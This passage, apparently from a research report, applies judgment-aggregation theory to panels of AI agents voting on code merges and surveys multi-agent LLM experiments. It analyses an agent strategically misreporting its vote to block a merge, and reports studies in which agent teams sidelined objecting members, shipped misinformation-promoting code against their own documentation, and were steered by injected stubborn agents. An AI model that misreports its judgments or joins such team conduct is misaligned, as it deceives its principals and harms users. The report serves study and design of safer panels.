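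The comparison so far treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open what happens when one is worse. For three agents, the answer follows from the same argument. At 80% reliability, merging is right in 64% of the disputed cases and wrong in 36%. If a wrongful merge is more than about 1.8 times (64/36) as bad as a wrongful refusal, the panel should refuse in those cases, as it does under the conclusion-based rule.

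Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised the model and favoured a premise-based rule for groups that want to be right about the reasons as well as the decision. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* considers a "sophisticated" variant that takes account of how large the majorities on the premises are. A larger majority is stronger evidence that a premise is true. Suppose 11 agents are each right 60% of the time and q is 50%. If both conditions pass by 6 votes to 5, merging is right with probability 36%. If both pass by 7 to 4, the probability is about 60%. The ordinary premise-based rule merges in both cases.

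### What counts as a premise

Dietrich and List extended the premise-based approach to quantities in 2026. The group picks some variables as premises, takes the median estimate of each, and calculates the other variables from those medians. They point out that the result is always consistent, that nobody can manipulate the group's estimates of the premises, and that these estimates are reasonably accurate if members tend to be competent on the premises. The main drawback is that the results depend on which variables the group picks as premises.

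The example of the three economists shows how much the choice of premises can matter. If the premises are output per worker and the number of workers, GDP comes to 2,756 billion euros. If they are output per worker and GDP, the number of workers comes to 27.4 million rather than the median estimate of 26 million. If they are the number of workers and GDP, output per worker comes to about 111,500 euros rather than the median estimate of 106,000.

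Dietrich and List think this is harmless where it is clear which variables depend on which, but a real difficulty in systems such as an economy or a climate, where everything affects everything else. In *How groups make good decisions* (2026), an article from his university, LMU Munich, List says that what matters is how a group aggregates its judgments and "how the questions to be assessed are structured". He mentions systems of several AI agents among the applications. The merge panel is one of the easier cases because the maintainer's rule names the conditions.

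Even then, someone has to choose how detailed the premises should be. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example in which the premise-based rule gives opposite results at two levels of detail. Suppose tests count as adequate (T) if either an automated suite or a manual review covers the change, and scope counts as authorised (S) by either the work order or a later message. B accepts T because of the automated suite, and A accepts it because of the manual review. C accepts S because of the work order, and A accepts it because of the later message. No agent accepts any other ground. If the panel votes on T and S, both pass and it merges the change. If it votes on the four grounds, each fails by 2 votes to 1 and it refuses to merge.

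### Voting on one question at a time

In sequential voting, the panel takes the questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority vote. If its earlier rulings already settle a question, the panel follows them even if a majority disagrees. This procedure does not require anyone to separate premises from conclusions.

If the merge panel starts with T and S, it accepts both and must then merge. If it starts with T and M, it accepts T and rejects M, so it must reject S. If it starts with S and M, it must reject T. In this profile, the panel overrules the majority on whichever question comes last, and the order of the first two doesn't matter.

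Grossi and Pigozzi retell an example from Dietrich and List in which the order of voting also reverses the direction of reasoning. Three presidents agree by majority that they should act against a country if and only if it has weapons of mass destruction. One majority thinks it has no such weapons, but another wants to act. If the presidents vote first on the weapons and then on the link, they must not act. If they vote first on acting and then on the link, they must accept that the weapons exist. Similarly, when the merge panel votes on T and M first, its decision not to merge leads it to record that the change is out of scope.

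The rule gives up independence, as the premise-based rule does, and it can require more computation. At each step the panel must check whether its earlier rulings leave the next question open. This is easy for three questions linked by one rule, but no known method is fast for every set of logical formulas. Nagai and Ono identify this check as the procedure's bottleneck, and for their judgments about what must be true, they reduced it to a small covering problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

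Sequential voting suits a panel when its questions arrive over time and others have already acted on its earlier rulings. A panel that certified the test suite on Monday and approved the scope on Tuesday would then have to merge on Wednesday, whatever its members now think about merging. But if the order of the questions reflects only which request came in first, the timing of the requests can decide the outcome.

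### Choosing the closest consistent set

A distance-based rule treats all the questions alike. It compares every consistent judgment set with the agents' own and picks the one that involves the least disagreement. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets differ. In symbols, the group adopts a consistent set J that minimises

d(J, J₁) + d(J, J₂) + … + d(J, Jₙ).

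Grossi and Pigozzi work through the court case that has the same structure as the merge panel.

| Candidate | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T, S, M} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {T, ¬S, ¬M} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {¬T, S, ¬M} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {¬T, ¬S, ¬M} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The panel's majority verdicts, {T, S, ¬M}, would score 3, but the rule excludes them because they are inconsistent. Consistent majority verdicts always have the lowest total, so the rule departs from majority voting only when the majority verdicts are inconsistent.

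Here it ends in a three-way tie, but the tie depends on how we measure distance. Duddy and Piggins, whose objection Grossi and Pigozzi describe, think the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. A and B differ on S and M, for example, but they differ on M only because they differ on S. Duddy and Piggins proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. On that measure, A is one step from B and one from C, while B and C are two steps apart. The panel now merges because A's set has the lowest total distance, 2, compared with 3 each for B's and C's sets and 4 for {¬T, ¬S, ¬M}.

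Miller and Osherson suggested another variant, which looks for the smallest change to the agents' votes that leaves every agent consistent and makes the majority verdicts consistent too. For the merge panel, one changed judgment is enough. If B also rejects T, the majority verdicts match C's judgment set, and if C also rejects S, they match B's. Merging would take two changes, so under this method the panel refuses to merge, but the method doesn't settle whether the reason is S or T.

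Distance-based rules require the most computation of those in the table. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that finding the result under the Hamming distance is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer could solve quickly with a small number of queries to an oracle for NP problems. Ten independent conditions give only 1,024 consistent sets to compare, but 40 give more than a trillion. The completeness result concerns the worst case. The paper also restates the central step as an integer program, a standard form for which solvers exist, and suggests adapting methods that work well in practice for a closely related voting rule.

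Computer scientists developed these rules to merge databases or sensor readings that contradicted one another. The rules suit problems like these, which have many linked facts, equally trusted sources and no obvious premises. Anyone who uses one for decisions also needs a way to break ties.

### Higher thresholds

A panel can also stay consistent by accepting a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its agents accept it, where k is the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda.

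The counting argument is the same as for the panel with K conditions. If all k propositions in such a set passed, fewer than 1/k of the agents would reject each one, so at least one agent would accept all k and contradict itself. Letting propositions pass with exactly (k − 1)/k support would not guarantee consistency. In the merge profile, k is 3 and exactly two thirds of the panel supports each of T, S and ¬M, so all three would pass despite being inconsistent.

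With three agents, a threshold of more than two thirds requires all three to agree. Since these agents disagree about every proposition, the panel decides nothing. A longer checklist raises the threshold. With ten conditions, the conditions and the refusal to merge make a minimally inconsistent set of 11 propositions, which puts the threshold above 90.9%. A panel needs unanimity whenever it has no more members than the largest minimally inconsistent set has propositions.

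The panel can also accept propositions without accepting what they imply. Suppose 20 of 100 agents reject only T, another 20 reject only S, and the other 60 accept both. T and S pass with 80% each, but M has 60% and its negation 40%, so the panel accepts both conditions and reaches no decision on merging. It could add whatever its rulings imply, in this case M, without becoming inconsistent. But then the votes on T and S would help decide M, so the rule would give up independence as well as completeness.

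In return, the plain threshold rule takes little computation and gives agents nothing to gain by misreporting their judgments, because the result on each question depends only on the votes on that question, and an extra vote for a proposition never counts against it. The rule suits a panel that can pass unresolved cases to a person. The merge panel, for example, could refer an empty result to the maintainer.

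A designer who cannot accept silence can use the veto rule instead, which always settles every question but here rejects all three.

### Following one agent

The simplest rule is to adopt one agent's judgments. The result is complete and consistent, the rule requires no computation, and no agent can gain by misreporting. However, it ignores the other agents' information. In the model above, with r at 80% and q at 50%, a single agent makes the right decision 82% of the time, compared with 90% for three agents under the premise-based rule. Following one agent makes sense when it is much more reliable than the rest.

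Taking turns or drawing lots would give each agent the same influence over time, but to guarantee consistency, the same agent must decide all the linked questions. If A rules on the tests, C on the scope and B on the merge, the panel accepts T and S but rejects M, as in the original paradox.

### Misreporting out of loyalty

Suppose the panel uses the premise-based rule, and B knows how the others will vote. B opposes the merge because it thinks the change is out of scope, but S will pass with the votes of A and C. A accepts T and C rejects it, so B's vote decides T. If B falsely reports that the tests are inadequate, T fails and the panel refuses to merge.

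Grossi and Pigozzi present this example, in general form, for agents who care only about the conclusion. B's true judgment set is {T, ¬S, ¬M}. An honest vote leads to {T, S, M} and the false vote leads to {¬T, S, ¬M}, each of which differs from B's set on two questions. By voting falsely, B gets the result it wants on the merge but loses the one it wanted on the tests. An agent that cared equally about all three questions would gain nothing.

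A loyal agent may well care most about the merge, because the merge is what affects its principal. If B answers honestly about T, it would then seem to be complicit in a change that nobody authorised.

If all the agents serve the same principal, B has less reason to vote falsely than it first appears. To know that a false vote will work, B has to know how A and C vote, and their votes are evidence that could change its mind about the merge. Suppose all three agents are right 90% of the time. On its own evidence, B thinks merging is right with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. After taking the other agents' votes into account, it should raise that to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. B still has a reason to block the merge if it thinks the others are unreliable, if their votes add nothing to evidence it has already seen, or if a mistaken merge would be very harmful.

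This reply fails when the agents have different principals. A and C may be applying their own principals' standards for what is within scope, in which case their votes give B no reason to think its own principal would accept the change.

C could use the same tactic by falsely rejecting S. If B and C both use it, the panel concludes that the tests are inadequate and the change is out of scope, although most members believe neither. Later decisions may rest on those conclusions.

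Some other rules are vulnerable to the same false report. Under the distance-based rule, the report turns the three-way tie into a clear win for {¬T, S, ¬M}, with a total distance of 3. The conclusion-based rule is not vulnerable, because an agent that opposes merging can do no better than vote against it.

The difficulty of working out a successful lie might protect some panels, but with two premises and a simple "and", B can find its lie at once. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that deciding whether an agent can manipulate the premise-based rule is NP-complete when the agent wants the result to be as close as possible to its own judgments in Hamming distance. In the cases used for the proof, one agent has the deciding vote on many premises and gains only if it finds a combination of answers that makes a complicated formula true. No known method finds such combinations quickly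 in every case. As the paper notes, the result does not show whether typical cases are hard.

### Control over the questions

Under sequential voting, an agenda setter who knows the votes can get the group to adopt A's, B's or C's judgment set by choosing the order of the propositions, even if every agent votes honestly. Voting on M last leads to a merge, and voting on either condition last blocks it.

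Under the premise-based rule, the wording of the premises can have the same effect. Suppose, as in an example from Grossi and Pigozzi that applies directly here, the organiser replaces S, "the change is within scope", with E, "either both conditions hold or neither does". T and E together are logically equivalent to T and S together, so the merge rule is unchanged.

| | T | E: both conditions hold or neither does | M |
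|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | no | no |
| Majority on the premises | yes | no | |

Although no agent has changed any of its judgments, the panel now accepts T and rejects E, so it must reject S and refuse to merge.

E is an unnatural question, so a maintainer might notice it. Choosing whether to use T or its two grounds as premises looks much less suspicious, and it can reverse the decision just as easily. The obvious protection is to fix the premises, their level of detail and their order before anyone knows how the agents will vote. This limits deliberate steering, but an order chosen in good faith can still decide the outcome.

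### When the agents can be lined up

All these rules work for any combination of votes. Ordinary majority voting is enough if the agents fit the pattern mentioned earlier, in which they can be lined up in one fixed order so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The side that says yes can change from question to question.

List (2002) named the pattern "unidimensional alignment" in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. "Alignment" here refers to the arrangement of people along a single dimension and is unrelated to AI alignment.

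Suppose five agents differ only in how strict they are.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| S | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| M | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The majority's judgments are those of agent 3, the middle agent. With an even number of agents, the panel accepts whatever both middle agents accept and leaves a question open only when the vote is tied. List also proved that for an odd-sized group with votes of this kind, majority voting is the only rule that treats all members and all propositions alike and always gives a complete and consistent result.

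On the merge agenda, the agents can line up unless A's, B's and C's judgment sets all occur in the group. Another of Dietrich and List's conditions, "value-restriction", is equivalent here. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no agent accepts together. In {T, S, ¬M}, only A accepts both T and S, only B accepts both T and ¬M, and only C accepts both S and ¬M, so the group would meet the condition if any one of the three agents were removed.

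For quantities, Dietrich and List use a slightly stricter condition called comonotonicity. Of any two members, one must give estimates at least as high as the other's on every issue. One member then has the median estimate on every issue, and the medians are consistent because that member's estimates are. The three economists don't meet this condition because the one with the lowest figure for output per worker has the highest for the number of workers.

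This approach gives up universal domain, and whether that is safe depends on the group. Grossi and Pigozzi cite election research by Regenwetter and colleagues, who found that real electorates systematically violate such conditions. In a large enough group, somebody will hold almost any opinion the rules allow. But while the conditions guarantee consistency, a group can also be consistent without meeting them. In List's calculations, a panel of 1,001 agents with odds of 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 contradicts itself only 0.1% of the time, even though it almost certainly contains agents of all three kinds.

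Experiments are needed to determine whether discussion among models produces such an ordering, but the operator can check each set of votes for one and use another rule when there is none.

### Averaging probabilities instead of votes

Yes/no votes don't record how sure the agents are. Suppose each agent is 90% sure of its judgment on each condition, T and S, and treats the two as independent. A then gives merging an 81% chance of being right, while B and C each give it 9%.

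The simplest way to combine these opinions is to average the probabilities of the four possible outcomes: both conditions hold, only T holds, only S holds, or neither does. The result is always coherent, because an average of probability distributions is a probability distribution. T and S each get a probability of 63%, and merging gets 33%.

However, as with Nehring's two investors, the conditions are independent in every agent's probabilities but not in the average. If they were independent in the average, the chance that both hold would be 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%, rather than 33%.

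This affects what the group learns from new information. Suppose the maintainer confirms that the change is within scope. None of the agents thinks this has a bearing on the tests, so their probabilities for T stay at 90%, 90% and 10%, and the average stays at 63%. But if the group averages first and then updates, its probability for T falls to 0.33/0.63, or 52%. A panel that needs 60% confidence in the tests would therefore accept them if the agents update before averaging, but not if the group averages before updating, even though the evidence is the same.

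Geometric averaging avoids both problems in this example. For each of the four outcomes, the group multiplies the three agents' probabilities and takes the cube root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. T and S stay independent, and the result is the same whether the maintainer's message arrives before or after the averaging. But any agent that gives an outcome zero probability rules it out for the whole group, and the group's probability for merging no longer depends only on the agents' probabilities for merging.

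Both methods treat the agents' opinions as competing estimates. If each agent instead has separate evidence, and the conditions started at 50%, the group should combine the evidence rather than average the opinions. If two agents favor T and one opposes it, and all are equally sure, T again stays at 90%.

| Method | T | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities of the outcomes | 63% | 63% | 33% |
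| Average T and S separately, then multiply | 63% | 63% | 40% |
| Geometric average of the outcomes | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| Combine as separate evidence | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The spread from 33% to 81% is due entirely to different assumptions about where the agents' opinions came from. If they all read the same test report, treating their opinions as separate evidence would count that report three times. But if each ran its own tests, averaging their opinions would discard most of the evidence.

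Probabilities also do not remove the original paradox once someone needs yes/no answers. If the panel accepts whatever is more likely than not, the first three methods in the table all lead it to accept T and S but reject M. As before, a high enough cut-off prevents this. If each of k propositions has a probability above (k − 1)/k, the chance that at least one is false is below 100%, so they can all be true together. With a cut-off of two thirds, the panel can make only one ruling from the plain average. It rules against merging, with a probability a third of a percentage point above the cut-off.

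A panel that only has to decide whether to merge can avoid the conversion by comparing its probability for M with the confidence that the maintainer requires, and keeping its views on T and S as probabilities. This works well if the agents' stated probabilities are accurate and every later step can use them. The problem returns if a deployment script needs a yes or no on whether the tests passed.

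## What experiments with groups of language models show

A group of language models needs a rule for linked questions only if it votes on linked questions. Most current systems instead collect several answers to one question and return a single answer, so there is no other group answer for it to contradict.

### How groups of models decide

According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most multi-agent debate systems take a majority vote, use a separate model as judge, or have the agents talk until none of them disagrees. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) calls majority voting the status quo in most systems that combine several models' answers. Some systems weight the votes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares consensus and plain majority voting with a vote that gives more weight to judges that report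 more confidence after a debate.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) tested consensus, voting and judges with Llama 3 models. Consensus worked best on questions that mainly require knowledge, while voting and judges worked better on questions that mainly require logic. Every method produced one final answer per question.

A merge panel that used these methods would normally decide only M. A majority vote on M is the conclusion-based rule. A judge model would read what A, B and C wrote and give its own verdict, which resembles following one agent that has read the others' responses. For example, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) prompts a representative agent to turn its peers' responses into one coherent conclusion. Consensus avoids the paradox by waiting until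 the agents agree, since a unanimous group of consistent agents is consistent.

The theory of these systems also concerns one question at a time. *Debate or Vote* (2025) considers independent agents that choose among several answers. If the correct answer is even slightly more likely than each alternative, the chance that a majority vote selects it approaches 1 as the group grows. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails when agents share errors. The guarantee also doesn't cover agents that are fairly reliable on each condition but not on the merge itself.

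Rankings are an exception, since a ranking consists of linked judgments. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina et al. (2026) had four models rank values for ethnographic research, then used three methods to combine the rankings of three models at a time. One method, Kemeny-Young, is a distance-based rule. It picks the ranking that disagrees least with the models' rankings, counted pair by pair. All three methods scored 8 to 10 points higher than the average single model on two measures of accuracy. Three rankings are enough for majorities on pairs of values to form a cycle, but the reported scores don't show how often this happened.

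Agents can also make linked decisions that no one calls votes. For example, a team of coding agents may approve one piece of work after another, and each approval affects what the team should approve later.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent that used the same model. The agents in each team had different roles and a common goal. The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025. In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethical constraints.

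Ten of the tasks involved a consultancy and drew their scenarios from US enforcement actions against companies. In one, a bank wants to earn more from lending, and its data show that its most profitable customers are often poorer households that refinance and pay late fees. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate their deliberations. Seven models then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on its business value and its ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave.

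In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work among coding agents. The agents built a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital treatment policy that could save money by missing cases of sepsis. The researchers scored both systems by running the code.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and refusals received top marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

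People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. They judged what each proposal would do if carried out, and gave no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. The gap was in the same direction but somewhat smaller. The raters were not ethicists. Only one person rated each proposal, so the check does not show how much different raters would agree.

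Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teams divided and coordinated their work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, went ahead without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents did raise concerns, but their colleagues often ignored them. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. In effect, the team followed a decision rule that nobody had chosen, in which agents that objected lost their say.

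When one agent proposed something unethical, others also tended to add caveats instead of rejecting it. In the lending task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed an alternative. But a team recommended looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, and added a plan to document its reasons in case regulators objected.

One run of the news task resembles the merge paradox more closely. The team's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but its code gave higher ranks to articles with higher misinformation scores. Misinformation made up 88% of its top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. Different agents wrote the documentation and the code, and neither detected the conflict.

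This can happen when different agents decide linked questions, as in the earlier case where A ruled on the tests, C on the scope and B on the merge. It would be an aggregation paradox if each agent had a complete and consistent view on all the questions. But nobody asked the agents for such views, and the one that wrote the ranking code may have made a mistake.

The coding agents already needed a peer's approval for their work, but this did not solve the problem. In another run of the news task, an agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it. Its reviewer approved the strategy, despite having written a more balanced algorithm for its own part of the system. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests without checking whether the new work conflicted with their own.

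The researchers also varied the consultancy's structure across 90 organisations of three to 16 agents, but this made little difference. The agents' prompts mattered more. Organisations scored higher on ethics when fewer of these prompts encouraged agents to ignore it.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, reduced the gap on most tasks. The table shows how much scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a team replaced a single agent.

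| Task | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis policy | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis policy | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 scored higher on ethics than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between its solo and team scores remained. Sonnet 4, an older Claude model, showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 showed no gap because its ethics scores were low even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini also showed no gap, and its teams often failed at basic coordination, such as sending emails in the right format.

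These differences suggest that much of the gap comes from how particular models behave in teams. Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", which their results support if alignment is a property of a model. This report defines alignment more narrowly, by each agent's judgments on its own evidence. The model usually behaved well in the single-agent runs, where it saw the whole task, but this doesn't show that each team member judged well in its role. The reviewer that approved the misinformation strategy apparently did not. An agent that only projected revenue may have done nothing wrong on the evidence it had, but the communication director wrote the complete proposal, so at least one agent saw the whole plan.

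### When agents follow the majority

Agents on a panel may also influence one another's judgments before anyone counts the votes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical experiment, 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported and asked which one of the two opinions it wanted to support.

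Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. For almost all the models and opinions, the probability that an agent picked the first opinion closely fitted

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards the first opinion. If β is 0, agents are equally likely to choose either opinion.

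Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. But when 95% of the group supports the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 4% of the time. Support for the second opinion therefore stays at about 96%, even though agents would tend to abandon it if they started from an even split.

A large enough bias lets the group escape. When β is above 1, a group can remain stuck only if the size of h is below

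√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a group with h = 0.3 would drift back to the opinion it favours.

In groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a large initial majority usually prevailed on one question but never on another. Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", almost all the groups settled on that instead. But groups that started with a large majority for fossil fuels over renewable energy always switched to renewables.

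By this formula, a group can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for the ChatGPT model. A stuck group stays at a position it would otherwise reject because it started close enough to that position. The percentages do not measure how often groups reach such positions, but outsiders can push them there. De Marzo and colleagues moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to a new opinion on gender by adding 35 agents that never changed their minds, and the group kept that opinion after the 35 had left.

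This is conformity rather than an aggregation paradox, because each group considers a single question and its position is whatever most members say at the time. The study also calls a group "aligned" if it holds the position it would reach from an even split. No principal defines the right answer, and some of the opinion pairs are trivial, such as cats or dogs. The prompt also encourages conformity, because it gives an agent no evidence except the others' opinions, omits the agent's own previous opinion, and asks for an answer without reasons.

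Conformity could still affect a panel with linked questions. Suppose the merge agents see all the votes and each adopts the majority's view on every question. B accepts S, C accepts T, and A rejects M, so every agent now holds the group's contradictory set {T, S, ¬M}. The agents might instead follow the majority only on T and S and work out M for themselves, and then they would all agree to merge. An experiment would have to ask about all three questions to tell which happens.

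### Why a small group may not predict a larger one

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents trying to coordinate. In each encounter, two agents chose between the same two words without seeing each other's choice. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, chosen because earlier work had found them sensitive to bias. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and checked the simulations against direct runs.

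In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had. It also created preferences where individual agents had none, and in some cases the group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

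Group size also mattered in List's calculations, but his agents voted independently. In Flint and colleagues' study, agents change their choices in response to earlier encounters, so a group can reverse its members' first preferences. In both cases, the results for a panel of three are a poor predictor of what a panel of 24 will do.

But the groups choosing words do not make linked judgments, and they succeed with either word if everyone uses it. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between individual and collective preferences, not a conflict with human values. An agent's first choice of word is therefore no evidence that the agent was aligned in the sense used here.

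### What happens to facts and opinions in discussion

Conversation may be a poor way for agents to share evidence before a vote. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked what happened to facts over three rounds of discussion on 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news issues. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. They marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue.

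By the end, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the type of issue and which agents could talk to each other. GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they discussed the news issues in a fully connected group, compared with 19.2% when they rewrote their answers over three rounds without contact. A fact missing from the answers may still be in an agent's memory, but a program that reads only the final answers will not receive it.

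The agents' positions converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority agreed with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Since there were only two possible answers, this suggests that the model's own leaning had a moderate rather than decisive influence.

Wan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Mixing models from different developers helped more. A group of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 60% of the critical facts on news issues, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%.

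Groups of agents also discussed less controversial ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of these wrong. Lost facts probably explain some of the errors, but the groups also started differently from the single model, with the facts divided among the agents. The comparison also favours the single model because it uses only cases that model got right, and some of its correct answers may have been lucky.

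These experiments show information disappearing and positions converging, but not consistent judgments combining into a contradiction. The researchers also assigned the agents' positions, so the agents did not begin with judgments that a principal would endorse. For a merge panel, the practical danger is that C's report of a test that fails at random drops out of the conversation and everyone then accepts T. Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems use a shared record of evidence, which would at least keep the report where the other agents could find it.

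Discussion can also increase differences among agents. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 discussions in groups of five agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents' range of perspectives was about a third as wide as that of the human assemblies, but it grew during discussion, whereas people's views moved closer together. This result may be compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding, because they measured yes/no positions and Flechtner measured broader perspectives. Agents could come to agree on an answer while their reasons for it become more varied.

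The difference matters for the proposal to make majority voting safe by using discussion to line agents up in a single order. Agreement on M alone does not show that the agents are in such an order. Flechtner found only small gains in a related kind of consistency, whether participants who share considerations also share policy preferences. Those gains appeared mostly on tractable questions and less on ethically contested ones.

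An agent's public answer may also differ from its private one. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) examines agents that side with the majority in public but disagree in private. Whether discussion improves on a majority vote depends on how readily agents voice their dissent, and their instructions change how often they withhold it. Two agents that publicly accept T may therefore not both judge the tests adequate.

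### One model trained on many consistent authors

The discursive dilemma has appeared in an experiment where a language model served as the aggregation rule and the group members were simulated authors. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) wanted to explain why the language models of the time contradicted themselves. One model's output placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Betz and Richardson suggested that a model trained on many people's writing in effect takes a separate vote on each sentence.

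To test this, the researchers simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items, which one can think of as tennis players ordered by height. The simulated authors wrote texts in a simple artificial language, stating only what they believed. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on each society's texts. They used the probability the model assigned to "taller" rather than "shorter" as a measure of its belief that one player was taller than another.

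The models' beliefs closely matched the authors' votes on sentences about which most authors had expressed a view. The researchers also checked constraints requiring that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. Some models violated as many as one in five of these. Models tended to violate more of them when their society's vote shares did too, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers had built the authors to be consistent, a guarantee that the agents in the other experiments lacked. The authors had no principals, so alignment did not apply to them.

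The one-in-five figure is based on degrees of belief, so it is not the rate at which majorities contradict each other. For three statements that cannot all be true, Betz and Richardson counted a violation whenever the two lowest degrees of belief added up to more than 1. In the merge profile, T, S and ¬M each have two thirds of the votes, so the violation is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Degrees of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 also violate the constraint, even though a majority accepts only two of the three statements. The measure is also stricter than probability theory, which allows T, S and ¬M to each have a probability of two thirds.

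The researchers then had each model write texts that drew out the consequences of its existing beliefs, and trained it on those texts. In models trained on texts by 15 authors with diverse views who stated only some of their beliefs, this reduced violations from about 15% of the constraints to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' own texts brought no comparable improvement. The successful method gave up independence, because a model's belief in one sentence could now change because of its beliefs in others.

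Betz and Richardson left open how far this explains contradictions in models trained on ordinary language. In their follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), they again used small models trained on artificial texts. They found that training a model on text it had generated gradually brought its degrees of belief into line with logic and probability theory.

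Single models can be inconsistent in other ways too. Kaesberg describes work by Yang and colleagues in which models' votes depended on the order of the options, though less so for more powerful models. Today's models are far more capable than those in any of these studies, so the old error rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would contradict itself on T, S and M. An experiment on the paradox would have to measure this before combining votes.

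### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have directly tested the discursive dilemma in a group of language models. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. It would need a set of code changes, a fixed merge rule, and agents that judge T, S and M on every change.

The researchers should ask each agent about the three propositions in separate conversations, before it sees any other agent's answers. An agent asked all three questions together might adjust its last answer to fit the first two. If the researchers asked only about T and S and worked out M themselves, every agent would automatically be consistent. They should also repeat each question and vary its wording to separate settled judgments from chance answers.

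They would then discard the agents whose judgments break the merge rule, because otherwise a contradiction in the group's judgments might come from a member's own contradiction. But agents may contradict themselves more often on difficult changes, where votes are also likely to split. The researchers should therefore report how many agents they discarded and the results with those agents included.

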